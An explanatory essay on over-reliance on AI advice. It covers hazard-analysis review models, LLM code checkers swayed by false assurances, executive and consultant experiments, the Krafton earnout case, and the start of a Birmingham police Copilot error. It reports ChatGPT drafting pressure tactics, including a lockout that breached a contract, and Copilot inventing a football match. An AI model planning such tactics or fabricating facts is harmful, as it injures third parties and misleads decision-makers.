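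Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. They gained more on the 88 events that the aid handled properly than they lost on the other 12. If the aid had failed on about 20 events, the advantage would have disappeared, assuming the same rates of gain and loss. An average like this is a reasonable way to judge help with pressing buttons but a poor way to judge a hazard analysis, where one missing hazard can matter more than fifty correct entries.

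Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had not announced (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors). Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A company that asks for two signatures on an AI draft may therefore get less protection than it expects, particularly against hazards the draft leaves out.

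### Four ways a draft can narrow a review

Siddique applies this research to safety engineering. The "competence shadow" of the title refers to how people's reasoning narrows when they work from an incomplete AI-generated analysis. Siddique divides competence in safety work into five parts: knowledge of the technology, knowledge of the standards, experience of how systems fail in use, understanding of the setting, and judgement about risk. Language models are strongest on standards and documentation, while the other parts depend more on having watched real systems fail.

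The running example is a robot that cares for elderly people. An unexpected arm movement is minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not react to a warning. An AI trained on general robotics literature might correctly list collisions and mechanical failures but leave out how a confused person behaves around the robot.

Siddique describes four ways such a draft could affect the engineer who reviews it, and gives each a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the engineer's ability remains.

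The draft's categories shape what the reviewer thinks of as a hazard. If an assistant organises its analysis of the carton sealer by machine part, the reviewer will probably check that every part is listed and never think of the cheaper card. Siddique assumes a reviewer can still think of 80% of the possible hazards, which gives a factor of 0.8.

Reviewers also have to divide their effort between checking the items in the draft and looking for ones it left out. Checking thirty items is a finite job with visible progress, while the search for missing ones could go on indefinitely. Siddique assumes that 70% of the effort goes into checking and 30% into the search.

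An AI draft can also affect engineers' confidence in their own findings. An engineer who thinks of a hazard that the AI also listed will keep it, but if the AI did not list it, the engineer may doubt it is real and drop it. Siddique assumes that engineers keep 70% of the hazards they find that the AI did not list.

The fourth effect is that managers may allow less time for the review. Some vendors and consultants claim that AI can cut certification work by 60% to 80%, and managers see a draft appear in minutes. In Siddique's example, the time is cut from 40 hours to 24. The finished document doesn't show what the engineers would have found in the other 16 hours, so the manager may cut the time again on the next project.

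### What the formula gives for each way of working

Suppose a machine has 100 hazards. Siddique assumes that a skilled person working alone would find 85 of them and that the AI would find 65. In an AI-first review, the person looks for the 35 hazards the AI missed. If reading the draft had no effect on the person, they would find 85% of those 35, or about 30, for a total of about 95.

Siddique multiplies the first three factors to estimate how much of this ability survives:

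0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168

Multiplying by 0.6 for lost time leaves 0.101. The reviewer's chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed falls from 85% to 0.101 × 85%, or about 8.6%. That amounts to three of the 35 hazards. As a share of all the hazards, the result is:

0.65 + (0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85) = 0.68

The AI and the reviewer together find 68 hazards, which is 17 fewer than the same person would have found alone with enough time.

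Most of the loss appears to come from how reviewers spend their effort, which lowers the total from 89 hazards to 72. The cut in hours lowers it by only two because Siddique applies that cut last, when little of the reviewer's ability is left to lose. If it were applied first, the same cut would lower the total by 12.

Siddique compares AI-first review with three other arrangements:

| Way of working | Who does what | Hazards found out of 100 |
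|---|---|---|
| AI-first review | The AI drafts the list and a person checks it | 68 |
| Clerical help only | People do the analysis, while the AI formats tables and looks up standards | 84 |
| Independent analysis | Three people and the AI work separately, then a lead analyst merges their lists | 88 |
| Person-first review | A person finishes a list, then asks the AI for gaps | 90 |

In a person-first review, the person finds 85 hazards before seeing anything from the AI, so 15 remain. The AI would normally find 65% of these. Siddique takes off 30% because the person's list may steer the AI towards the same ideas, and another 30% because the person will reject some good suggestions:

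0.85 + (0.15 × 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.90

For independent analysis, Siddique starts from the chance that everybody misses the same hazard. If the three people and the AI had unrelated blind spots, this would happen about once in a thousand hazards (0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.35). People with similar training tend to overlook similar things, however, so Siddique assumes a correlation of 0.3 and a 0.4 chance of a shared blind spot. Together these remove 12 hazards from everyone's reach:

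1 − (0.3 × 0.4) − (0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35) = 0.88

Using the AI only for clerical work gives 0.85 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5), or 0.84. The small loss allows for tasks that look clerical but affect the analysis. For example, an AI that tidies a table might merge two hazards that need different safeguards.

### Problems with the figures

Siddique says that the factors are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The calculation therefore cannot show that a real AI-first review would miss 32 hazards in 100, but it can show how strong the effects would have to be to do harm. If a person alone finds 85 of 100 hazards and an AI finds 65, AI-first review matches the person alone when the reviewer keeps about 67% of their ability to find what the AI missed. Siddique's factors leave 10%, so even if they are much too pessimistic, AI-first review could still find fewer hazards than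 the person alone.

An organisation could measure this figure itself by taking a system with well-known hazards, removing some of them from an AI draft, and counting how many the reviewers put back. It would compare that count with how many of the same hazards other engineers found when they analysed the system from scratch. Siddique expects the effect to change with experience. Engineers might be strongly influenced at first, learn to compensate, and then become complacent, so one test at the start would not be enough.

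One of the printed results is wrong. Siddique says that AI-first review would do no harm if the AI found at least 74% of the hazards. The paper's own formula gives 84%:

0.85 × (1 − 0.101) ÷ (1 − 0.101 × 0.85) = 0.84

If an AI found 74 hazards, the total after human review would be only 76, nine fewer than the person would find working alone. The AI therefore has to find almost as many hazards as the person would alone before it is safe to let it write the first draft.

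The figure for person-first review has a more serious problem, because the formula leaves out time pressure even though Siddique states that it affects the person's initial analysis. Applying the same factor of 0.6 reduces the hazards the person finds from 85 to 51, and the AI's suggestions bring the total to 67, one fewer than in an AI-first review. If neither review loses any time, person-first review finds 90 hazards and AI-first review finds 70. The two find the same number when people have about 63% of the time they need.

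These figures probably exaggerate the effect of lost time, because they are calculated as if 40% less time meant 40% fewer hazards found, whereas people usually find the obvious ones early. Still, they suggest that staff need enough time for their own analysis, as well as doing it before they see the AI's. A manager who tells staff to write their own list first, but gives them one afternoon because "the AI will catch the rest", could lose most of the benefit.

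The comparison with independent analysis is also unfair, because it compares three people and an AI with a baseline of one person. The same formula gives 0.878 without the AI and 0.879 with it, so almost all the improvement comes from the two extra people. A fairer comparison would also put three people on the AI-first review, which raises its result from 68 to 73. This assumes the three reviewers work independently, which is optimistic given how little a second person helped in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues.

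The table also does not show that person-first review is better than independent analysis. Person-first review leads by two hazards because Siddique subtracts shared blind spots from the independent-analysis result but not from the person-first one. A person and an AI working one after the other could also share blind spots.

None of the four formulas includes false alarms. Siddique measures only the share of real hazards that end up on the list, so an AI that listed every conceivable mishap would get a perfect score. In the earlier test of generated HAZOP worksheets, at most 37% of the scenarios were valid. At that rate, a draft containing 65 real hazards would also contain about 111 invalid entries. A reviewer would have to remove these, leaving less time to look for missing hazards, and might remove some real hazards by mistake.

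Siddique also assumes that the hazards the AI missed are no easier for a person to find than any others, which may be too pessimistic about people. In a factory, those hazards may be the ones staff know best, such as the magnet in the drawer. But a polished draft could make talking to the operators seem unnecessary.

The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but Siddique's advice to safety assessors does not depend on them. An FMEA table that engineers reasoned through can look identical to one they merely edited. Existing standards for software tools focus on whether the output is correct, and they do not count a plausible but incomplete list as a malfunction. Siddique wants assessors to ask how people and the AI divided the work on each part of an analysis. A company can answer this easily if it keeps a dated copy of the list its staff made before anyone consulted the AI.

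### Deciding before seeing the advice

Researchers have tested a simple version of person-first review, in which people commit to an answer before they see the AI's recommendation. This is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that such features reduce overreliance on AI, and Siddique cites this result to support keeping people's analysis separate from the AI's.

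Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same 2021 study for the finding that people with a low "need for cognition", who take less pleasure in effortful thinking, are more likely to over-rely on AI. This is a problem for a company that hopes to rely on individual diligence, because the reviewers most prone to over-reliance may not think for themselves unless the procedure requires it.

Asking the AI to explain its answer is a more popular safeguard, but a less dependable one. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises research in which explanations can increase overreliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A finished sudoku, for example, takes far less time to check than to solve. But the only way to check whether a hazard list is complete is to look for hazards, which is the work the draft was supposed to save.

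These experiments differ from a hazard analysis. Overreliance usually takes the form of commission errors, in which people accept wrong advice. Someone who has already written down "likelihood: high" has a reason to stop when the assistant rates it "low". A reader has no such prompt to notice a hazard missing from the draft, and the training Skitka and colleagues tested shows that a remedy for one kind of error may not work for the other.

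Deciding first should still help with omissions, because people who have no list to read must search for themselves. In Skitka's experiment, the students without an aid missed almost none of the events that the aid would have left out. But those students never received advice, so the experiment did not test whether advice is safe when it comes after people have decided. Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers do hazard analyses under each way of working. Until someone runs them, the case for deciding first in safety work is a reasonable inference from simpler tasks.

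Managers could also follow the rule without getting the benefit. A production manager who knows the AI can immediately produce a full list could write "moving parts, hot glue, electricity" and submit that as an independent analysis. A stricter rule would require evidence that can only be gathered on site, such as notes from watching the line for an hour and from asking each operator what they do when a box jams. The AI would then have a more substantial analysis to check for gaps.

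### Using a second AI as the checker

Replacing a human reviewer with a second AI may not make the review of an AI draft more reliable. A second AI doesn't get tired, but language models can also accept what they read too easily, as Liu and Gao found when they asked models to check computer code with the help of another tool's report.

The models had to decide whether short pieces of code contained a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Liu and Gao used 916 pairs of functions written in C or C++. One function in each pair was vulnerable, and the other was the same function after a programmer had repaired it. A static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, supplied notes about the safety checks in each function. The researchers sometimes replaced these with false notes. Some were false assurances that a missing check was present. Others were false alarms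 that a check was missing when the repair had added it. In all, they ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations from four vendors.

True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, which could be due to chance. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 points for one DeepSeek model, and by 13 to 19 points for four of the seven models in a follow-up test.

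False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and often improved it. When a note wrongly described a check as missing, the model looked for the check and found it. It was much less likely to dispute a note that wrongly described the check as present, even though the code contained all the evidence needed to catch either error.

This is worrying for a safety reviewer because an AI-generated risk assessment contains many assurances, such as "The guard switch stops the sealing head when the guard is open." An AI checker might save time by challenging an exaggerated hazard but still accept a safeguard that doesn't work, which can leave someone working next to a live machine.

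A small preliminary study by Liu and Gao found a result similar to that seen in the cockpit. A model given 30 pairs of functions judged both functions correctly in 10 pairs, and in 11 when it also had facts from the analyser. When Liu and Gao presented the same facts as a checklist, the number fell to five or six, because the model tended to declare a function safe once it had dealt with the listed points. Its statements about individual lines of code were almost always correct. Most of its mistakes were omissions and errors of judgement, and in several cases it abandoned its own correct view in favour of a note.

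Telling the checking model to be sceptical did not reliably work. The most promising instruction, which presented the assurances as claims to verify, improved accuracy by 18 points in the first set of tests, but the gain did not hold up on new data. Asking the model to think again was no better. In the preliminary study, this changed seven verdicts, five of them from a correct "safe" verdict on repaired code to a false alarm.

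Splitting the job into separate steps worked better. Liu and Gao had a model check each note against the code in a separate request, then showed the auditing model which notes had failed. On 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances and did not lower it when they were true. The gain for a second model was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Even so, a company that wants an AI to check AI-written work should probably have it test the claims one by one, starting with claims that something is safe.

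The company should also ask the second AI for its own list before showing it the first one's draft. Like independent analysis by people, this avoids anchoring the checker on the draft. It does not remove shared blind spots, which in Siddique's formula account for almost everything that three people and an AI fail to find. Two language models that learned from much the same text could share more blind spots than two engineers from different trades.

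Liu and Gao's remedy also depends on having something to check against. The models in their study could check the code to see whether a safety check existed. An AI that reviews a risk assessment for the carton sealer has only documents, and if the first AI worked from the same documents, the two may agree only because they share a source. To verify the sentence about the guard switch, somebody has to test the switch and ask the operators whether they ever bypass it.

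## Managers advised by chatbots: experiments and the Krafton judgment

Senior managers often want advice on matters that nobody can check until the managers have acted, such as where a market is heading or whether a contract leaves room to avoid a payment. Researchers have measured how executives and consultants handle business problems with a chatbot's help. A Delaware court judgment of March 2026 describes in detail how a chief executive consulted ChatGPT about a liability of up to $250 million, and what his company did next.

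### Executives forecasting a share price

In *Research*, a 2025 article for Harvard Business Review, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders describe an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with peers, while others consulted ChatGPT, and both groups forecast again. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their second forecasts were less accurate than their first. Those who talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

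The loss of accuracy is the weaker of these findings, because it depends on how one company's share price moved. Suppose the price is $130, and the average forecast is $128 among the peer groups and $137 among the ChatGPT users. The peers are more accurate if the price ends the month at $120, but the ChatGPT users are more accurate if it ends at $145, although nobody's reasoning has changed. Recruiting another 300 executives would not help much, since their forecasts would be judged against the same share price. A proper test of accuracy would need many companies over many months, including months in which optimistic forecasts proved right.

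The evidence for the rise in confidence is stronger, because each executive's confidence can be compared before and after, and the change does not depend on where the price went. Calling it overconfidence requires a comparison with results, but an organisation has reason to worry about any rise that comes without new information, because a manager who feels surer is likely to commit more money and ask fewer questions. The comparison with the other group also needs some care, because part of the gap arose from peers lowering each other's confidence.

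Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several explanations, including the AI's reliance on past trends, its lack of emotional caution, and people's deference to an apparent authority. The first has some independent support. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models forecast that recent price trends will continue, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic, and their forecast ranges were too narrow. In the paper's 2024 version, GPT-4 predicted an average gain of 2.2% for the following month, or about 30% a year compounded. An assistant that extrapolates in this way would probably give especially optimistic forecasts for Nvidia, whose price had multiplied during the AI boom.

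But executives are badly calibrated even without AI. The 2024 version cites a survey that asked chief financial officers for a range they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return. The return fell inside the range only 36% of the time. ChatGPT's ranges were much less misleading, so an executive who copied them might have become better calibrated. Fluent reasons can also make people surer of a number without improving it, so deference is a more plausible explanation for the rise in confidence than the model's narrow ranges.

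The article appeared in July 2025, so the executives used a version of ChatGPT that is now well over a year old. A newer model may forecast better, but it could also inspire more trust. A committee can check for unjustified confidence by having each member write down a forecast range before and after consulting the assistant. If the ranges narrow and nobody can name a new fact that justifies it, the assistant has only made the members more confident.

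### Consultants inside and outside the AI's ability

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some used GPT-4, then the leading model, and others worked without AI. About half of the consultants did 18 tasks involved in developing and launching a new shoe, which the researchers expected GPT-4 to handle well. Among them, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders rated over 40% higher.

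The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with staff. The researchers chose this case because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed what the figures meant. On this task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

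The two kinds of task look alike to a manager because both are ordinary consulting work and GPT-4 answered both fluently. The second also resembles the problem of the magnet in the drawer, because the numbers were accurate but the decisive facts were in what employees said about them. A model from late 2026 would probably solve that case, but some tasks will still be beyond it, and its users may find them no easier to recognise.

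### When a person and an AI beat either alone

To find out how typical such results are, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together.

Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a small correction for small samples. People with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.64, which would be 6.4 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points. But they scored an average of 0.23 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, so an organisation free to choose would have done better, on average, to leave the whole task to the stronger one.

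An organisation can rarely leave a safety decision to an AI alone, because somebody has to answer for the result. It is therefore more useful to compare people advised by an AI with people working alone, and that comparison favours using the AI.

The averages also conceal a split. In experiments where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better than the people, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same study, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI:

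| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people and the AI made unrelated mistakes, someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right about 88% of the time on the reviews and 95% on the birds. The participants came close to this on the birds but fell far short on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

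The same manager can be on both sides of this split, depending on the question. A production manager probably knows more than an assistant about how operators use a machine but may know less about a contract or an accounting rule, and so may overrule the assistant when it is right or accept its errors.

The results also depended on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination of person and AI scored 0.27 below the better of the two alone. When they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, it scored 0.19 above, although that gain could be due to chance. Deciding whether to restart a machine is closer to choosing from fixed options, while listing hazards is closer to open-ended work. This gives a manager some reason to ask an assistant for possibilities before asking it for a decision.

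Most of the AI systems in those experiments could not generate text. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with an almost entirely different set of studies:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
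| Comparisons behind the last figure | 370 | 171 |

The pattern is the same, and the small differences between the columns could be due to chance. Few of the 420 papers in the 2026 analysis measured the AI alone, so most of the researchers could not tell whether it would have done better without the person.

Results were better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. In 2024 only three experiments had divided the work in advance, too few to support a conclusion. Explanations from the AI had made no significant difference in 2024, but in 2026 they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Neither result shows cause and effect, since experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways.

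AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures for the 2026 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. They included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the models studied must be older than those managers now use.

In these experiments, researchers mostly gave tasks they could score to people with little stake in the answer. An executive may have strong reasons to want a particular answer, as the chief executive of Krafton did.

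### The contract Krafton wanted to escape

In October 2021, the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater survival game *Subnautica*, for $500 million plus an earnout, a further payment that depends on how a business performs after its sale. Will (2026), the judge in the later lawsuit *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, wrote that Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of the studio's revenue above $69.8 million, up to a total earnout of $250 million.

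The studio would therefore earn the full amount with revenue of about $150 million. Until revenue reached that level, each extra dollar of sales would cost Krafton more than three dollars. The formula also gave Krafton a reason to delay a successful game, because it counted only revenue up to the end of 2025, or up to June 2026 if the sellers chose to extend the period.

The contract protected the sellers from this. It left "operational control" of the studio, including launch dates, with founders Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire and chief executive Ted Gill for as long as any one of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious wrongdoing, such as a felony, fraud or intentional dishonesty.

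By spring 2025 the studio planned to release *Subnautica 2* in "early access" that August, selling the unfinished game and improving it with feedback from players. Krafton's finance team forecast that a successful launch, with over 1.67 million copies sold by the end of the year, would trigger the earnout. The team put the payment at $191.8 million in its base case and $242.2 million in its best case. Krafton's analysis valued the studio at only about $93.5 million.

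Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, had led the purchase and now thought the company had overpaid. He feared that paying the earnout would make him look like a "pushover". On 20 May he told Cleveland that he would have to answer for the resulting drop in the studio's book value, and asked whether there was any need to rush the release.

Several of Kim's colleagues disagreed. After looking at the latest version of the game, Krafton's creative director thought early access should go ahead that year. Thiago Oliveira, whom Krafton had assigned to support the studio, told a colleague he was beginning to think people were inventing excuses to avoid the earnout. Maria Park, the head of corporate development, told Kim that the game was not in such bad shape and that its condition would be open to debate in a lawsuit.

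In her most important warning, on 2 June, Park wrote that dismissing the three with cause would very probably not release Krafton from the earnout if the game met its sales goal. She added that Krafton would gain little except the satisfaction of punishing them, and would risk a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. Kim then turned to ChatGPT.

### What ChatGPT answered and proposed

ChatGPT's answer supported Park's warning. Kim complained to Park on Slack that ChatGPT "starts to answer" that the earnout would be difficult to cancel, and added that Krafton could "only be dragged around" under such a contract. Moments later Park sent him the clause that gave the three executives operational control. The translated phrase "starts to answer" could mean that earlier answers had been more encouraging, but nobody can check because Kim later deleted the conversation.

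ChatGPT also suggested setting up an internal task force, and Kim set one up called "Project X". Its job was either to negotiate a deal on the earnout or to carry out a "Take Over" of the studio. Kim then asked ChatGPT what to do if the negotiations failed. It produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which included pressure tactics and a roadmap for different scenarios. Kim passed this to Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations.

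Will found that Krafton followed most of the recommendations over the next month, and matched three of them to what the company did:

| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Present the dispute to the public as a matter of quality and fans' trust | Posted a message on the studio's websites on 12 June, falsely stating that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game again |
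| Lock down publishing rights and access to the game's code | Took control of the studio's publishing account on Steam, the largest PC store for its games |
| Prepare material for a legal defence | Sent the founders a letter demanding that they return to their old jobs, and collected evidence of Cleveland's film projects |

The studio could not launch the game without the Steam account. Gill asked for it back repeatedly, then began to negotiate. When the talks stalled on 27 June, Yoon wrote to Kim that it might be easier "to just do a takeover", and Kim replied, "Set a date." On 1 July Krafton sent dismissal letters to Gill, Cleveland and McGuire. The only reason the letters gave was that the three intended to release the game too early. Gill's replacement already ran another Krafton subsidiary and had never played any of the studio's games.

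### What the chatbot contributed

Kim wanted to avoid the payment before he asked ChatGPT anything. He had questioned the release date in May, and in the judge's account he was already considering dismissals when Park warned him against them. Neither the aim of avoiding the payment nor the idea of firing people therefore came from ChatGPT.

Some of the tactics may also have come from people. On 4 June, after talking to Kim, Yoon circulated a plan that included a draft announcement to fans suggesting that the game would be late and that the founders had not been involved in it. Will introduces ChatGPT's advice on winning over the public only after describing the events of 5 June, so Krafton may have had the idea before ChatGPT suggested it. Kim did suggest using ChatGPT to write the message to fans.

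The lockout is the clearest case of harmful advice. Will describes Krafton as taking over the Steam rights "as ChatGPT recommended", and the loss of operational control became one of Krafton's two breaches of contract. The opinion does not establish whether Kim had shown ChatGPT the clause on operational control. If he had not, ChatGPT could have mistaken the lockout for ordinary commercial pressure. Kim was in a better position to see the problem, because he had the clause in his Slack messages and ChatGPT's summary also recommended that he seek outside advice and prepare memoranda on the contract.

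How Kim used ChatGPT matters at least as much as any single answer it gave. ChatGPT gave him an accurate but unwelcome answer when he asked whether Krafton could cancel the earnout. He then asked how to proceed without a deal, and it helped him plan, because the question no longer prompted it to say that Krafton should pay what it owed. AI developers' rules against telling users what they want to hear would not have been enough, because ChatGPT had already given Kim bad news. It also needed to return to its first answer once the plan began to depend on ignoring it, and it did not do so in the part of the strategy that the court quotes.

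Krafton's staff could have stopped too. Yoon helped to run the campaign, the legal department drafted the letter, and other employees had to take over the Steam account and the websites. Kim had a head of strategy and a legal department, so he could probably have put together a similar plan without AI. ChatGPT most likely helped by supplying an organised plan quickly, when the colleague who had read the contract most carefully was advising against it. In the Nvidia experiment, executives became more cautious after talking to peers and more confident after consulting ChatGPT. Kim had both kinds of adviser and acted on the chatbot's plan, but one case cannot show that the chatbot made him more confident.

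### How the conversations became evidence of motive

The sellers' representative, Fortis Advisors, sued in July 2025. Krafton at first repeated its claim that the executives had tried to release the game too early. It then dropped this argument and instead justified the dismissals by accusing the founders of secretly going into semi-retirement and all three executives of downloading large amounts of company data.

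Will rejected the claim of secret retirement because Krafton had known about the founders' smaller roles for months. Their salaries had fallen from nearly $400,000 to $100,000, and Gill had entered the change in Krafton's own personnel system. McGuire had indeed downloaded 99,902 files and Cleveland 72,140. Will called this wrong, but found that the executives feared a lockout, were trying to protect the studio's work, and did not intend to deceive anyone.

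Motive became important because Krafton had learned of the downloads only after the dismissals. An employer can rely on misconduct that it discovers later, but it has to prove that it would have dismissed the person for that misconduct alone. Will therefore had to determine Krafton's motives in June 2025, and concluded that its "true focus" was avoiding the payment, citing Project X, Kim's Slack messages and the strategy that ChatGPT had written. Krafton was already planning a takeover in early June and found out about the files in July, so it could not easily persuade a court that it would have fired the studio's leaders over them.

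In *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, lawyers at Mayer Brown, emphasise the role of the chatbot's answers in this finding. They warn that litigants may have to hand over their conversations with an AI, which may lack the legal privilege that often protects what clients tell their lawyers. They add that the opinion sets no new legal standard for the use of AI. The title somewhat overstates the role of the chats, since Kim's messages to Park and Yoon were just as damaging and would have existed without ChatGPT. Dhanawade and colleagues also attribute the warning of 2 June to Krafton's legal team, whereas the opinion attributes it to Park.

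Conversations with a chatbot can still reveal what someone wanted to achieve before anybody drafted the official reasons. People word minutes and dismissal letters more carefully because they expect others to read them. Kim's request for a plan in case of "no deal" put the earnout at the centre of the dispute, but the dismissal letters mentioned only the game's readiness.

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation containing ChatGPT's answer that the earnout would be hard to cancel. The court learned of that answer anyway from his complaint to Park. If the deleted conversation contained anything in his favour, such as a question about how to keep to the contract, he could no longer show it to the judge. A company that uses an assistant for an important decision has good reason to keep the conversation, as it would keep a consultant's memo.

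Blaming the adviser would not have worked as a defence either. Directors have some legal right to rely on advisers, but Fortis was suing Krafton for breach of contract, and a company is still bound by its contracts when it acts on bad advice.

### The remedy and the settlement

On 16 March 2026 the court ruled that Krafton had broken the contract twice, by dismissing the three executives without cause and by seizing control of the studio. Will reinstated Gill as chief executive and ordered Krafton to return his access to Steam. On the day of the dismissals, a new studio board had resolved that the game could not enter early access without its approval. Under the judgment, Krafton could not use that resolution to override Gill's right to decide.

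Will did not reinstate Cleveland and McGuire. Both had already stopped working on the game day to day, and under the contract the studio kept its independence as long as at least one of the three remained in post.

To make up for the time the sellers had lost, Will also extended the earnout period by 258 days, the gap between Gill's dismissal on 1 July 2025 and the judgment. This moved its end from 31 December 2025 to 15 September 2026, and the sellers could extend it by another six months, to March 2027. The game could therefore still earn the payment that Kim had tried to avoid.

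The ruling left open whether Krafton also owed damages, a question for a second phase of the case that never reached a judgment. Gill and Krafton kept fighting over the early access launch after the ruling, according to *Subnautica 2 Devs Are Getting Higher Bonuses Than They Were Contractually Obligated* (Parreno, 2026). On 1 July 2026, exactly a year after the dismissals, Krafton announced that the two sides had settled and that the sellers had withdrawn the lawsuit. The Korean news report *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의* (문, 2026) notes that Krafton did not disclose the terms.

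The Next Web's *Krafton agrees to pay Subnautica 2 bonuses* (2026) reports that all the studio's staff will receive bonuses and that Gill is leaving again as part of the settlement. Its headline confuses Gill with Kim, who had used ChatGPT. Outlook Respawn's *Krafton Settles Unknown Worlds Lawsuit Over Subnautica 2* reports that the original deal had set aside 10% of the earnout for staff. Under the settlement, even people who joined after the 2021 sale will be paid, in three annual instalments, and Gill said that developers would get "significantly more" than originally planned.

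Without the terms, outsiders cannot tell whether Krafton paid more or less in total than the contract would have required. Parreno puts the game's early access sales at 4 million copies, more than twice the 1.67 million that Krafton's finance team had assumed in the forecast that alarmed Kim.

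## Police advice to Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group

In Birmingham, England, several people relied on an AI assistant's answer without knowing it came from AI, unlike Krafton's chief executive, who knew that his strategy came from a chatbot. A Microsoft Copilot search produced a reference to a football match that had never taken place, and West Midlands Police included the match in a report to the city's Safety Advisory Group, which was reconsidering a ban on an Israeli club's supporters. Senior officers approved the report, the group upheld the ban, and the chief constable twice told Parliament that the match had not come from AI.

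### Who decided to exclude the fans

A Safety Advisory Group is a local forum where the council, the police, event organisers and other bodies discuss the safety of public events. For a sports ground, its advice informs the safety certificate that the council issues. According to EPC Resilience's *The UK GPG to WSAG Part 2*, a national guide, these groups have no statutory status, and the law does not require anyone to hold or attend a meeting.

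Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the MPs who scrutinise the Home Office, concludes that Birmingham City Council was ultimately responsible for excluding the away fans because it issued the certificate. The police only gave advice, but the committee found that their advice was the main influence on the decision.

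Afterwards, officials disagreed about who should answer for the ban. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, wrote that "accountability and liability" lay with the advisory group and that the ban was not a police decision. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she could not override the force's risk assessment because the police are operationally independent. The advisory group, which was responsible for the decision, had accepted that assessment largely on trust and had not tested the evidence.

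### From the first briefing to the ban

The police had real grounds for concern. In early September they received intelligence that local tension was high, including a call in some communities to "arm themselves" before the match. They still planned for away fans to attend until they looked into Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. The Home Affairs Committee describes some initial disorder there by Maccabi fans, followed by a violent and antisemitic response from some local people.

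On 1 October an officer discussed Amsterdam with Dutch police commanders by video. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, told the Home Secretary that he could not establish exactly what the commanders had said. Nobody had recorded the call, and the officer had disposed of his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

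The force's silver commander, who was in charge of tactics, briefed the advisory group orally on 7 October. Cooke found this briefing materially accurate, except for a discrepancy about burned Palestinian flags, which another officer introduced. The next day the gold commander, who set the overall strategy, recommended that the group review the attendance of away supporters.

On 9 October the group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" because the proposal had faced some challenge. The gold commander replied by letter on 10 October that people in Amsterdam "were thrown into the river" and that the disorder was well organised and aimed at Muslim communities. The Home Affairs Committee later learned that some of the information in the letter came from an AI search.

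The police gave another oral briefing on 16 October about protests against Israeli teams elsewhere in Europe and the concerns of local communities. The group then decided not to admit any away fans, and its chair advised Aston Villa to cut the away ticket allocation to zero. The Prime Minister publicly called this the wrong decision.

The chair asked the police for a written report and arranged a meeting on 24 October for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". Mahmood said in a statement that the police intelligence "hardened" at this point (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 14th January 2026*, 2026). The group upheld the ban, and the match went ahead without Maccabi's supporters, but policing it still cost about £2 million.

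### What the written report got wrong

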